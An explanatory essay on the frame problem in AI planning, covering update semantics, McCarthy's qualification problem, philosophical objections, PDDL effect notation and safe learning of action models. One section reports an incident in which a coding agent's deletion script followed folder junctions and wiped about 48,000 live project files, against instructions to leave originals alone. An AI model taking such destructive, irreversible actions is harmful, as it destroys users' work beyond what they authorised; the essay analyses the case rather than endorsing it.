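Sharafi and Shahbazi (2026), in *Alternating Abduction and Planning over Temporal Dynamic Knowledge Graphs*, proved what this approach achieves in an expressive logic. They study knowledge graphs, which are collections of stated facts about individuals, combined with an ontology, a set of general statements about classes and relations. An action deletes some stated facts and inserts others. A reasoner, a program that decides what follows logically, then determines what else is true. If the new state is consistent, three things hold:

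- If a fact follows now but did not before, the action really added something, and the fact would not follow from the surviving old facts alone.
- If a fact no longer follows, the action removed at least one member of every minimal set of stated facts that used to support it.
- If the action added and removed nothing, exactly the same facts follow as before.

Suppose archive was in a folder named "home". Moving it deletes the statement that archive is in home and inserts the statement that it is in backup. The action's description does not need to list the resulting changes to report's location. The reasoner can now derive that report is under backup, and it can no longer derive that report is under home unless some other stated fact supports this.

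The unwanted result of the earlier example does not arise, because the graph never contained the statement that report was *not* under backup. In these graphs a missing fact is unknown, not false, so no stated fact had to be removed. If the graph had contained that statement, the new state would be inconsistent.

The theorem requires the ontology to stay fixed and the reasoner's answers to be exact. A further result, that a defined fact changes exactly when its definition does, also requires that no action directly insert or delete that fact. Sharafi and Shahbazi state three limits.

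A constraint that only forbids a state does not determine how to resolve a violation. Suppose the ontology allows a file to be in only one folder, and an action inserts "report is in archive" without deleting "report is in work". The reasoner detects the contradiction but cannot determine whether the report has left the work folder or the move should have been refused. The modeller has to supply a policy for this.

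Second, an action cannot delete a derived fact directly. To stop report from being under backup, the action must remove the stated facts that imply this.

Third, the update can lead to conclusions that do not follow under other theories of change. Suppose an agent knows only that report is in work or in archive. It then deletes any copy in work, and the action inserts the statement that report is not in work. The new state entails that report is in archive. But report may have been in work before the deletion, in which case it is now in neither place. An older method, which updates each possible state separately, avoids this mistake.

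The approach can also be slow, because in the worst case the time that known methods need to check the consistency of such an ontology grows faster than exponentially with its size. Sharafi and Shahbazi ran their tools on six small benchmarks with five reasoners, which all gave the same results. However, the incremental modes they could test, which are meant to save time by reusing earlier work, answered some checks wrongly after facts were removed. Such errors can leave the agent believing something that is no longer true.

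### A script that deleted 48,000 files

In September 2026 a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The developer has since deleted the post, which TechRadar covered in *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. Antipov (2026) gives the most detailed account in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, and notes that there is no independent confirmation of the scale of the loss.

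By this account, the developer had asked the agent to refresh a "mirror", a copy of the project on a Windows computer. The agent found that the existing script could not update the mirror in place, so it wrote a script to delete the old copy. The mirror contained 614 junctions, which are links that look like ordinary folders but lead elsewhere on the disk. The script followed these links and erased the contents of the working project, though it left the junctions in place. According to its log, it deleted 55,550 files, of which only 7,332 belonged to the old mirror.

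The script also damaged the folder containing the project's local version history, and the developer had no current copy in a remote repository. The script had finished by the time the agent reported that it had broken something. According to 24 Канал's *Claude Code видалив 48 000 файлів користувача, а потім просто перепросив*, which draws on TechRadar's coverage, the developer had told the agent to work on copies and leave the originals alone, and the agent's other ten tasks had gone well.

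If the account is right, the loss was the kind of indirect effect that causal rules describe. The deletion was meant to remove every file found under the mirror. Because of the junctions, some files had two paths, one through the mirror and one in the project, so deleting a file by one path also removed it from the other. A theory that treated different paths as different files would have wrongly implied that the project was safe. Predicting the loss requires both a rule about junctions and the fact that this mirror contained some.

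It is unclear from the reports whether the model lacked the information that the mirror contained junctions, or had it but failed to work out what the script would do with them. Inspecting the folder would have helped only in the first case.

The mistake can also be described as an unlisted precondition instead of an indirect effect. Deleting everything found under a folder is safe only if no link leads out of it.

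### Preconditions that nobody listed

John McCarthy illustrated the qualification problem in his 1980 paper on circumscription with the example of crossing a river in a rowboat. The oars and rowlocks must be present and unbroken, and they must fit each other. Adding many more requirements makes the rule for using the boat almost impossible to apply, and people will still think of others.

The action table for the two files also omits preconditions. It lists three for a move, but on a real computer the agent also needs permission to change both folders. No other program may have locked the file, the new path must not be too long, and the disk must not be full, fail or be unplugged during the move. No list is complete, because obstacles can come from any part of the world and most of the conditions have exceptions of their own. Even a complete list would be of little use, because before every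 move the agent would have to prove that each obstacle was absent, including ones it could not check.

McCarthy's answer was to assume by default that nothing unusual stands in the way. In the notation of the situation calculus, with Listed(a, s) for the preconditions that somebody did write down, this is

Listed(a, s) ∧ ¬Ab(a, s) → Poss(a, s)

An action is possible if its listed preconditions hold and the action is not abnormal. Separate rules describe the known obstacles, such as the rule that moving a locked file is abnormal. Under circumscription, the agent concludes that it can move the file report unless its information implies an obstacle.

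Under this default, a proof no longer guarantees that the plan will succeed, only that the agent knows of no reason why it should fail. An agent that never checks for obstacles will know of few such reasons. The agent also treats a common obstacle and a very rare one alike as long as it doesn't know that either is present. To weigh them by likelihood, it would need probabilities, which somebody would have to estimate. If a move fails for no known reason, the agent can infer that something was abnormal, but not what it was or how to fix it.

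Minimising abnormality also brings back the ambiguity of the Yale shooting problem. Suppose a colleague locks report and the agent then tries to move it. Either the locking works and the move fails abnormally, or something abnormal prevents the locking and the move succeeds. Each outcome contains one abnormality, so minimisation does not favour the first, which is the obvious one. Causal information again resolves the ambiguity. By default, the reasoner assumes only that there are no obstacles at the start, and it accepts later obstacles only if something causes them. Nothing has caused an obstacle to locking, so the locking works and causes an obstacle to moving.

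The same constraint can block an action in one system and produce an indirect effect in another. Most file systems allow only one file with a given name in a folder. If the archive folder already contains a file named "report", one program will refuse to move another file with that name there, while the standard Unix move command normally replaces the old file, so the indirect effect is that the old file is lost. McCain and Turner's causal laws can express both kinds of constraint, but the modeller has to know which kind applies.

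### Dennett's robots

Daniel Dennett's essay "Cognitive Wheels" (1984) illustrates these difficulties with a story about three robots. The first, R1, needs its spare battery, which is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. R1 pulls the wagon out of the room, but the bomb is also on the wagon and explodes. R1 knew the bomb was on the wagon but had not worked out that moving the wagon would move the bomb too, the same kind of indirect effect as in the folder example.

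Its successor, R1D1, deduces the implications of an action before performing it. The bomb goes off when R1D1 has just proved that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls and is starting a proof about how often the wheels will turn. The designers then build R2D1, which can tell relevant implications from irrelevant ones. The bomb goes off again while R2D1 sits outside the room, listing thousands of irrelevant implications to ignore.

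Dennett thought that AI research had revealed "a new, deep epistemological problem" that generations of philosophers had overlooked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as the problem of how an agent can know when it has revised all the beliefs that its action affects. The agent can safely assume that the rest of the world is unchanged only after it has revised them all.

McDermott's "sleeping dog" strategy, which updates only the parts of a description that an action changes, is a good answer to the problem of the second and third robots. An ordinary planning program never processes the colour of the walls, so it spends no time proving that the colour is unchanged or classifying it as irrelevant.

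The strategy does much less for R1. Somebody still has to specify that things on a wagon move with it, or the program will leave the bomb's recorded position unchanged. The encyclopedia has a milder example, in which a robot takes a cup from a cupboard without considering that the cup may have a spoon in it. This hardly matters if the robot's goal doesn't involve the spoon, but overlooking a bomb does matter, and the robot needs to tell the two cases apart before it acts.

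### Fodor on relevance

Jerry Fodor compared the frame problem to "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". He argued that an agent cannot simply limit itself to the relevant consequences of an action, because nobody can specify in advance which those are. Anything the agent knows could turn out to be relevant, just as a discovery in one science can bear on a theory in another. Fodor believed that people can use information from any source when forming beliefs, and he took this to be a fundamental barrier to explaining belief formation as computation.

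One reply appeals to bounded rationality, the idea that a reasoner with limited time and computing power should be judged by how well it uses them. People also miss consequences they had the information to foresee, as novice chess players do. If human thinking is fallible in this way, a machine need not be perfect either. Fodor accepted that people have limits but denied that this answers the question. A system that stops early still needs some way to decide what to consider before it stops, and human error does not explain how people usually consider the right things.

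Fast retrieval does not solve the relevance problem either. A search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second, without examining all the information it stores, but someone has to type in the two words. The encyclopedia points out that the real puzzle is how a system could work out for itself that bananas and mandolins were relevant to its task.

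Murray Shanahan and Bernard Baars offered a more constructive reply in 2005, based on Baars's global workspace theory. In their proposal, many specialised processes run in parallel, each looking for information relevant to its own specialty, so no central process has to review everything the agent knows. The processes compete for access to a shared workspace, which broadcasts the winner's information to all the others. This explains how an agent could notice a relevant fact without searching through every irrelevant one. The proposal doesn't explain how the processes acquire their specialties, or how the competition comes to favour information that matters over information that is merely conspicuous.

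### Fridgeons

Fodor also attacked the common sense law of inertia. The law assumes that facts persist, usually on the grounds that most things do not change when an agent acts. Fodor defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on. Switching on the fridge then turns every particle in the universe into a fridgeon, so a trivial action changes an enormous number of facts.

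The trick works with files too. If we call a file "archival" when a folder named "archive" exists anywhere on the disk, then creating that folder changes a fact about every file, although the action table lists only one effect.

This is easy to solve as a problem in logic. Shanahan showed that a short formula can represent the effect of the switch on all the fridgeons, and a reasoner that treats "archival" as a defined term needs no further update rules. But Fodor's point was the metaphysical one that inertia is a sensible default only for a suitable choice of objects and properties, which the logic does not determine. The encyclopedia compares this to Nelson Goodman's riddle about "grue", a property defined so that past observations of green emeralds support absurd predictions about future ones.

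The argument matters little to people who build agents, because they choose fluents that help to describe goals and preconditions, and users don't set goals about fridgeons. It matters more for a system that has to find its own fluents, because the system needs some reason to prefer "in archive" to "archival".

### Dreyfus's regress of contexts

Hubert Dreyfus objected to the idea that an agent could use rules to determine what is relevant in each context. If a robot takes a cup from a cupboard to make tea, the relevant effect is that it can now fill the cup, but if it is cleaning the cupboard, the relevant effect is that the shelf under the cup is now exposed. So the robot must first recognise its context, which it can do only by picking out the relevant features of its surroundings. According to Dreyfus, those features are relevant only within some broader context, which the robot must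 also recognise, and so on without end.

A defender of rules can answer that the regress stops at the outermost context, which the designer fixes and the program works within. This describes successful systems accurately, since a chess program never has to determine whether it is playing chess. Dreyfus's followers reply that it describes only narrow systems, whose designers decided in advance what could be relevant, whereas people cope with contexts that nobody listed for them.

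Some researchers and philosophers concluded that agents should respond directly to their surroundings instead of reasoning from stored descriptions. Rodney Brooks built robots on this principle in the 1980s and 1990s. Dreyfus sympathised with the approach but thought those robots "finesse rather than solve the frame problem", because they reacted only to fixed features of their environment.

### Language models

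The philosophers were mostly discussing machines that store their beliefs as sentences and update them by rules, and large language models do neither. These models also handle requests about almost any subject, so the old reply that AI works only in narrow domains no longer applies. But some philosophers have argued that the frame problem also arises in neural networks, and a model that usually picks out relevant facts may still miss a crucial one.

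Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, tried to test this directly. The prompt casts the model as a city guide and lists ten facts, including a broken-down car, an apartment building that could collapse at any moment, train delays and mimosa in flower. A user wants to go to the library. The model has to identify the facts that affect the route and then suggest a route. In the same prompt, construction has closed the path near the café, and the user wants to take a train to a museum afterwards.

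Oka gave the prompt five times to each of 13 models or model versions, without examples. ChatGPT-4o graded the answers on six criteria, such as selecting relevant information and adapting to changes, with a maximum score of 60. OpenAI's o3 averaged 53.6, ChatGPT-4o itself 47.0, Gemini 2.0 Flash 44.6 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 41.0. The best small open models, Phi-3 and the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, scored about 28, and the others between 0 and 19. Oka concluded that some models may be acquiring the capacity to give "meaningful and stable responses" to the frame problem.

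The scores are weak evidence even for the task itself. Oka used one prompt and one grader, which was also one of the models under test. Oka hid the models' names from the grader but did not use human graders. Four of the small models gave the same answer all five times, so their repeated trials add no information. The prompt contains no map and does not give the library's location, so the grader had no correct route to check answers against and could judge only whether a proposal sounded reasonable. All the models are much less capable than those of late 2026.

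A more basic problem is that the prompt states the context and reduces everything the model might consider to ten numbered facts, which is most of what Fodor and Dreyfus thought impossible to mechanise. Sorting such a list takes common sense, and the small models' failures show that it is not trivial. But R1's designers could also have given the robot a short list of facts that included the bomb being on the wagon.

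A test closer to the original problem would give an agent a task in a large environment, leave it to discover what matters, and check the state of the environment afterwards. The mirror with 614 junctions would be a suitable environment, provided the disk had a backup.

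## How planning languages write effects

STRIPS, a planning program written for a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, treated actions like assignment statements, as McCarthy and Hayes had suggested. Most later planning languages have kept its format for describing actions.

### Add lists and delete lists

*STRIPS* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971) gave each action a precondition, an add list and a delete list. The program computes the next state from the current state s as (s − deletes) ∪ adds, a step called progression. For the two files, the plan starts from {work exists, report in work, notes in work} and produces three more states.

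| Action | Deletes | Adds | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| make-folder(archive) | Nothing | archive exists | work exists, archive exists, report in work, notes in work |
| move(report, work, archive) | report in work | report in archive | work exists, archive exists, report in archive, notes in work |
| move(notes, work, archive) | notes in work | notes in archive | work exists, archive exists, report in archive, notes in archive |

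Six fluents over three steps give 18 truth values to determine. The add and delete lists specify five changes. The other 13 values carry over without frame axioms, because a procedure outside the logic computes each next state and keeps every fact not on the delete list.

STRIPS used a theorem prover only within a single state, to check whether a precondition or the goal followed from the formulas stored there. An earlier planner by Cordell Green had used theorem proving for the whole search. According to Fikes and Nilsson, Green's planner could not solve a four-action problem in which a robot gathers three boxes, while STRIPS solved it easily.

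The program stored each formula once and recorded every later state as a list of differences from the initial state, so it did not copy unchanged facts. After report was moved, the list would contain one deletion and two additions, however many other files were on the disk.

John McCarthy's note *Formalization of STRIPS in situation calculus* (1985) later expressed the rule in logic, using a single axiom for all facts and actions. If an action's precondition holds, a fact is in the database afterwards if and only if the action adds it, or it was there before and the action does not delete it. This axiom has the same form as Reiter's successor state axiom, but one is enough because its variable ranges over the facts themselves.

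An action can have the same fact on its add list and its delete list. If move does not require two different folders, move(report, work, work) would both delete and add "report in work". *Semantics of AI Planning Languages* (Abdulaziz and Lammich) applies the deletions first, so the report stays in work. The opposite order would leave it in no folder. *On the Compilability and Expressive Power of Propositional Planning Formalisms* (Nebel, 2000) leaves the result of such a contradictory action undefined.

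### What a state may contain

The original STRIPS allowed any logical formula in a state, including general statements such as "an object in one place is not in a different place". Vladimir Lifschitz showed in 1987 that allowing any formula makes the rule unsound.

Suppose the initial state also contains the true sentence "report and notes are in the same folder". Moving report makes this sentence false, but the sentence stays in the state because it isn't on the delete list. According to the state, report is now in archive, notes is in work and both are in the same folder. If the state also contains the law that a file can be in only one folder, it is contradictory. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the theorem prover could now prove the goal, and the planner would stop with notes still in work.

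The planner failed because somebody added a true sentence to its beliefs. McCarthy's note calls this instability a defect of STRIPS and of other systems that update their beliefs without deduction. Putting the sentence on the delete list of the move action would help in this case, but whoever wrote the actions would then have to review all of them whenever somebody stored a new kind of sentence.

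Lifschitz's remedy was to allow a state to contain only atomic facts, such as "report is in work", and laws that hold in every state. An atomic fact contains no "not", "or" or "every". *Theory Lifschitz_Consistency*, part of Abdulaziz and Lammich's formalisation, contains a computer-checked proof of a version that allows only atomic facts. If the initial description is true and the lists describe every action correctly, the agent can perform any plan that the rule accepts, and the final description is true. Describing an action correctly is a strong condition, because the real action must change no atomic fact outside its lists.

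Fikes and Nilsson had partly anticipated the problem. They divided predicates into primitive ones, such as an object's position, and ones that depend on these, such as two boxes being next to each other. The program would store each dependent fact with the primitive facts that supported it, and stop using it once any of them was removed.

Most later planners use atomic facts with the closed-world assumption, which treats any fact missing from the state as false. The planner can then check a simple precondition by looking it up instead of proving it. This saves a lot of work, because theorem proving took between 73% and 85% of the running time in Fikes and Nilsson's three test problems. But the planner must have complete information. If nobody has checked whether archive exists, leaving it out of the state amounts to asserting that it doesn't.

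### The move action in PDDL

Drew McDermott and the committee of the 1998 planning competition designed the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) so that different planners could work on the same problems. It became the standard notation. The move action looks like this:

```
(:action move
  :parameters   (?f - file ?from ?to - folder)
  :precondition (and (in ?f ?from)
                     (present ?to)
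                     (not (= ?from ?to)))
  :effect       (and (in ?f ?to)
                     (not (in ?f ?from))))
```

- The first line names the action.
- The second declares three variables, which start with question marks. The variable ?f stands for a file, and ?from and ?to stand for folders.
- The next three lines are the precondition. The file is in the first folder, the second folder exists, and the two folders are different.
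- The last two lines are the effects. The file is now in the second folder, which is the add list, and no longer in the first. In an effect, "not" means "delete".

This description goes in the domain file, which contains everything that stays the same from one task to the next. A separate problem file lists the objects (report, notes, work and archive), the facts that are true initially, and the goal. The objects must include archive even though that folder doesn't exist yet, so the file represents its absence by leaving (present archive) out of the initial facts.

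The make-folder action has the precondition (not (present ?d)), which the simplest form of STRIPS doesn't allow. A translator can remove such negative preconditions by pairing every fact with one that means the opposite, such as (absent archive) for (present archive). Each action that adds a fact then deletes its opposite, and each action that deletes a fact adds its opposite. Nebel proved that this translation makes the description only moderately longer and keeps plans the same length.

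This is an example of compiling a feature away, which means translating descriptions that use the feature into a language without it. In *Principles of AI Planning*, Helmert and Nebel (2007) say that such a feature is apparently only "syntactic sugar", but that the translation can produce much larger descriptions or much longer plans. Nebel's measure allows the translator unlimited computing time but requires it to translate the actions without access to the initial state or the goal, because with them it could solve the problem itself and output a trivial one.

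### Conditional effects

Edwin Pednault's Action Description Language (ADL), published in 1989, added effects that occur only under certain conditions. PDDL adopted them. When an agent moves a folder ?d into a folder ?e, for instance, every file in ?d ends up somewhere under ?e:

```
(forall (?f - file)
  (when (in ?f ?d) (under ?f ?e)))
```

Conditional effects are one way to write down an indirect effect, provided the author has thought of it. Without them, the author would need a separate action for each possible combination of files in a folder, and ten files allow 1,024 combinations.

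Nebel proved that no translation can avoid this kind of growth if it lengthens plans by at most a constant factor. The proof uses an action that copies the truth values of n facts in one step. A plan without conditional effects adds and deletes the same facts regardless of the starting state. If the translated description is of moderate size and a single step may become, say, five steps, there are far fewer possible plans than the 2ⁿ combinations of truth values. Some plan would therefore have to work for two different combinations, and it would then also appear to solve a problem that has no solution.

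A compact translation is possible if plans may grow more. It splits an action into steps that first test every condition and record which effects are due, then apply those effects. An action with m conditional effects becomes at most 3 + 2m steps, so moving a folder with ten possible files takes up to 23. All the conditions must be tested first because they refer to the state before the action. For example, if an action that swaps the contents of two folders tested and applied its effects one at a time, it would move the first folder's files to the second, then move all the files back to the first.

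ADL also allows preconditions with "or" and other logical connectives. Nebel showed that replacing these with conditional effects requires more than linear growth in plan length. Removing the combination of arbitrary formulas and incomplete knowledge of the state requires more than polynomial growth, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false.

The extra features affect how compactly an author can describe a task and how long the plans are, but not the worst-case difficulty of deciding whether a plan exists. That problem is PSPACE-complete for every language Nebel compared, from basic STRIPS upwards. A program can solve it with a polynomial amount of memory, but all known methods can take exponential time.

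### Derived predicates

A conditional effect has to appear in every action that could trigger it. A derived predicate is a definition that the author writes once:

```
(:derived (under ?x ?y)
  (or (in ?x ?y)
      (exists (?z - folder)
        (and (in ?x ?z) (under ?z ?y)))))
```

An item is under a folder if it is directly in that folder or in another folder that is under that folder. The planner reapplies the definition in each new state, so moving a folder updates the location of everything inside it, at any depth.

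The first version of PDDL had a feature similar to derived predicates. The 2003 version dropped it because its meaning was unclear, and PDDL 2.2 restored it in 2004. Working out the derived facts takes little computation when the state is fully known. Rewriting a problem to remove derived predicates, however, can in the worst case make either the description or the shortest plan grow faster than any polynomial. Derived predicates can also shorten plans. In Sokoban, a puzzle where a player pushes boxes around a warehouse, a derived predicate can define which squares the player can reach, so the plan doesn't have to include each step of the walk to the next box.

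### Numbers and durations

PDDL 2.1 (Fox and Long, 2003) added quantities and time for the 2002 planning competition. If the two folders are on different disks, a move can require enough free space with `(>= (free ?to) (size ?f))` and reduce it with `(decrease (free ?to) (size ?f))`.

A planning problem with numbers can have infinitely many states. Malte Helmert proved in 2002 that planning with numbers is undecidable in general, meaning no program can always determine whether a plan exists. Actions that increase, decrease and compare numbers can imitate any computer program, so a general method would also solve the halting problem. The file example avoids this if sizes are whole numbers of bytes, because a disk's fixed capacity then allows only finitely many states.

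A durative action has a length, can attach conditions and effects to its start or end, and can require a condition to hold throughout. For example, an action that copies a large file to another disk might have a length equal to the file's size divided by the transfer speed, require both disks to stay connected throughout, and put the file in its new folder only at the end. Other actions can run in the meantime, so the planner has to keep track of unfinished actions as well as the current facts. In 2007 Jussi Rintanen showed that this raises the general planning problem from PSPACE-complete to EXPSPACE-complete, where the memory needed can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. He also identified conditions under which the problem is no harder than classical planning.

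Fox and Long acknowledged that their language could express more than the planners of the time could handle. PDDL 2.2 later added facts that become true or false at a set time, such as a network drive going offline at six o'clock. These can represent outside events only if their timing is known in advance.

### Uncertain outcomes

Other extensions let an action have several possible outcomes. An author can list the alternatives with "oneof" or, in the probabilistic version PPDDL, give each a probability:

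```
(probabilistic 0.9
  (and (in ?f ?to) (not (in ?f ?from))))
```

With this effect, a move over an unreliable connection succeeds nine times out of ten and otherwise changes nothing.

A fixed sequence of actions is then not enough. Adding a second attempt at moving report doesn't help, because if the first attempt succeeds, report is no longer in work and the second attempt is not applicable. The agent needs a policy, which assigns an action to each state it might reach, such as "if report is still in work, try again".

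Policies are harder to find than plans. Michael Littman proved in 1997 that deciding whether some policy reaches the goal with a required probability is EXPTIME-complete, so the worst cases provably take exponential time. This is true even if the agent sees the complete state after every action. If it sees only part of the state, the corresponding problem without probabilities takes doubly exponential time in the worst case.

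A common shortcut is to replace an uncertain action with one deterministic action for each possible outcome. Any classical planner can solve the resulting problem, but it will plan as if the agent could choose the outcome, and so pick the action that succeeds. This does little harm if the agent can check the result and try again, but it is a poor way to plan a deletion that might remove the wrong folder.

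### Unforeseen effects and new objects

All of these extensions require the author to know what could happen. Suppose a synchronisation service publishes every file that arrives in archive. An author who knows about the service can write a conditional effect, and one who is unsure can write an uncertain outcome. PDDL has no way to state that an action may also have effects that aren't listed. If the author doesn't know about the service, report remains private in every state the planner computes, because the rule copies any fact that the action doesn't delete.

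Standard PDDL also fixes the set of objects in the problem file, so actions can't create new ones. Archive could be listed there because the user had already chosen its name. Files that will come out of a downloaded zip file are harder to list, since nobody may know how many there are or what they are called. People writing problem files sometimes include spare names for actions to bring into use, but they have to guess how many are needed. Each spare name also enlarges the search. With 20 folders, for example, one spare file adds 380 possible moves.

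A language could instead allow actions to create new names without limit. Kutluhan Erol, Dana Nau and V. S. Subrahmanian proved in the 1990s that this, too, makes it undecidable in general whether a plan exists. An agent with a command line doesn't need a complete list of names in advance, because it can unpack the zip file, list the folder to learn the names, and then plan the remaining moves.

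## Where an agent's action model comes from

PDDL defines the format for writing down an action, but a person or program has to supply the content. Traditionally, an expert writes the action model by hand. A program can also infer one from records of past runs, and a language model can translate one from a prose description.

### Writing a model by hand

The model's author first decides which objects and fluents it needs, then lists the preconditions and effects of every action, and finally describes the initial state and goal of each task. *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* (Juba, Le and Stern, 2021) calls this knowledge engineering "notoriously hard". *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (Aineto and Scala, 2024) counts it among the main bottlenecks in applying planners.

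Describing an action correctly is harder than learning the notation. Even the short move action for the two files can be wrong in several ways, with quite different symptoms.

| Mistake in the move action | What happens with the two files |
|---|---|
| No precondition that the destination exists | The planner skips make-folder, and the first move fails when the agent runs it |
| No delete effect | The planner finds the right plan, but its final state has each file in both folders |
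| Extra precondition that the destination is empty | The planner can move either file to archive, but finds no plan for both |
| The two folders swapped in the effects | Moving a file leaves it where it was, so the planner finds no plan |

The extra precondition and the swapped folders show up immediately, because the planner finds no plan for a task that clearly has one. The missing precondition shows up only at run time. The missing delete effect can go unnoticed for years, until someone wants the agent to remove the work folder once it is empty.

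An agent can accept plans that will fail if its action model lists too few preconditions for an action, or reject plans that would work if it lists too many. A program that learns the model from incomplete evidence can be designed to favor one of these errors over the other.

### Learning from recorded runs

Stern and Juba (2017), in *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, considered agents whose actions must never fail, such as tiny robots delivering a drug inside the body. These agents cannot experiment, but they may have records of earlier successful runs, perhaps controlled by a human operator.

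Such a record, called a trajectory, alternates between states and actions. The learner cuts it into triples (s, a, s′), where s is the state before action a and s′ is the state after it. A literal is a fluent or its negation, and a state here contains one literal for every fluent. Each triple supports three inferences:

1. A literal that is not in s is not a precondition of a.
2. A literal that is not in s′ is not an effect of a.
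3. A literal that is in s′ but not in s is an effect of a.

Rule 1 holds because the action succeeded without that literal. Rule 2 holds because an effect is true once the action is over, and rule 3 because nothing but the action could have made the change. Over all the triples for one action, the rules give a lower and an upper bound on its preconditions and effects:

∅ ⊆ pre(a) ⊆ ⋂ s

⋃ (s′ − s) ⊆ eff(a) ⊆ ⋂ s′

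Safe action model learning chooses the largest possible set of preconditions and the smallest possible set of effects. The algorithm starts with every literal as a precondition, including contradictory ones, and no effects. It then goes through the triples, deleting preconditions by rule 1 and adding effects by rule 3.

### Two observed moves

Suppose the learner has records of both valid plans for the two files. In run 1 the agent moves report first, and in run 2 it moves notes first. Both runs contain the action move(report, work, archive), but the agent takes it in different states.

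| Fluent | Run 1, before | Run 1, after | Run 2, before | Run 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work exists | True | True | True | True |
| Archive exists | True | True | True | True |
| Report in work | True | False | True | False |
| Report in archive | False | True | False | True |
| Notes in work | True | True | False | False |
| Notes in archive | False | False | True | True |

The six fluents give twelve literals. Run 1 eliminates the six that were false before the move and leaves six candidate preconditions: both folders exist, report is in work and not in archive, and notes is in work and not in archive. The location of notes is irrelevant, but run 1 alone is not enough to rule it out. Run 2 eliminates the two candidates about notes, because the same move succeeded with notes already in archive, so four preconditions remain. By rule 3, both runs show the same two effects, that report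 is in archive and that it is no longer in work.

The evidence still allows 16 × 4 = 64 models of this action. Any subset of the four remaining literals could be the true preconditions, which gives 16 possibilities. The effects have four possibilities, because "work exists" and "archive exists" were true after both moves, so rule 2 cannot exclude either one. In some of the 64 models, moving a file creates the destination folder if it is missing.

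### Why the cautious model is safe

Stern and Juba call a learned model safe if, whenever it allows an action, the action is also applicable in reality and leads to the state that the model predicts.

For the first part, a real precondition was true before every recorded success, so rule 1 never removed it. The learned preconditions therefore include all the real ones.

The second part covers effects that the learner missed. Suppose moving a file creates a missing destination, but the learner missed the effect "archive exists". That fact was true after every recorded move. If it had ever been false before a move, rule 3 would have added it to the effects. So it was also true before every recorded move, and rule 1 kept it as a precondition. The learned model therefore allows the move only when archive already exists, in which case the missed effect changes nothing.

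The cautious model matches reality at each step, so it also matches over the whole sequence. Any plan that is valid in the cautious model is valid in the real one, even though the learner never found out which of the 64 models is true.

McCarthy's default for the qualification problem was optimistic. This learner is pessimistic, and assumes that whatever was true every time may have been necessary.

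The proof needs several assumptions:

- The records give the complete and correct state before and after every action.
- Actions are deterministic, and nothing else changes the world.
- Preconditions and effects are plain lists of literals, without "or" and without conditional effects.
- The fluents cover everything that matters. If the disk had free space during every recorded move but free space is not a fluent, the learned model will not mention it.

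Juba and colleagues consider their assumptions reasonable for video games and for warehouses with reliable sensors. An LLM agent's log usually doesn't meet them, because it contains the commands and their printed output but not the state of the disk before and after each command.

### What caution costs

The drawback is that some solvable tasks look unsolvable. With run 1 alone, the learner would not move report once notes had left the work folder. Even with both runs, it finds no plan for undoing the archiving, because neither run includes a file moving from archive back to work.

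Juba and colleagues proved that the cautious model allows at least as much as any other safe model that fits the same records. Safely allowing more requires more records or a stronger assumption about how actions resemble each other.

The 2021 version of the method takes the second approach and learns the template move(f, x, y) instead of separate actions for particular files. It considers only literals about the template's parameters: whether f is in x, whether f is in y, and whether each folder exists. A single recorded move then yields preconditions and effects for every file and every pair of folders. With a hundred files and two folders, the 2017 version would need a record of each of the 200 possible moves before it could use them all.

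The template version also assumes that each parameter stands for a different object. If a recorded action uses the same object for two parameters, the learner can't determine which parameter an effect belongs to. An extended algorithm handles such cases by splitting the action into substitutes, whose number can grow exponentially.

Juba and colleagues also calculated how many recorded runs are enough. Let N be the number of ways to fit a fluent to the parameters of an action. Then

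m ≥ (2N ln 3 + ln(1/δ)) / ε

trajectories ensure, with probability at least 1 − δ, that at most a fraction ε of new tasks wrongly look unsolvable. In the file example N is 5, four for move and one for make-folder, so 280 runs are enough when ε and δ are both 5%. The number of files does not enter into it. The guarantee does require the new tasks to come from the same distribution as the recorded ones, so it says little about an agent that archived files for a year and must now restore them. In practice the method can need far less. In experiments on twelve standard planning domains, it recovered the real action model every time from at most two trajectories.

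### Learning from failures

Failed actions also provide information, but the cautious model cannot use it. Aineto and Scala therefore also keep an optimistic model, which includes only preconditions that the evidence has shown to be necessary.

Suppose the agent tries to move report before archive exists, and the move fails. The failure means that at least one real precondition was false. Of the four candidates left after the two successful runs, only "archive exists" was false then, so it must be a real precondition. When several candidates are false at once, the learner has to keep several explanations until another run distinguishes between them.

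A plan from the cautious model is guaranteed to work. If even the optimistic model yields no plan, the task has no solution. If only the optimistic model yields one, the agent can neither guarantee success nor rule it out. Aineto and Scala proved that, with enough examples, both models converge on the true one. Some of those examples are failed actions, though, which are harmless when a file move is refused but unacceptable for the robots in the bloodstream.

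### Translating prose into PDDL

Many environments have no suitable records but have a description in ordinary language. A language model can translate that description into PDDL and leave the search to a planner. It can also predict effects directly, without writing down a model. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats this approach separately.

A translation can be valid PDDL and still describe the wrong task. Suppose the user asks for both files, report and notes, to be in archive, but the language model writes the goal as `(in report archive)`. The parser, planner and validator have no access to what the user meant, so the file parses, the planner finds a two-step plan that leaves notes in the work folder, and the validator accepts it.

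*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) measured how often this happens. The researchers compiled 145,918 pairs, each containing a description and a correct PDDL problem file, about stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles. Their program compares a model's file with the correct one by turning both into graphs of objects and facts. It adds to each goal any fact that must be true whenever the goal is reached, then looks for a one-to-one match between the graphs. A model's file therefore counts as correct even if it expresses the same task differently.

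Most of the files GPT-4o wrote parsed (96.1%) and had a solution (94.4%), but only 24.8% described the right task. The best result was 34.2%, from Gemma 2 27B, an open model that the researchers had trained for the purpose.

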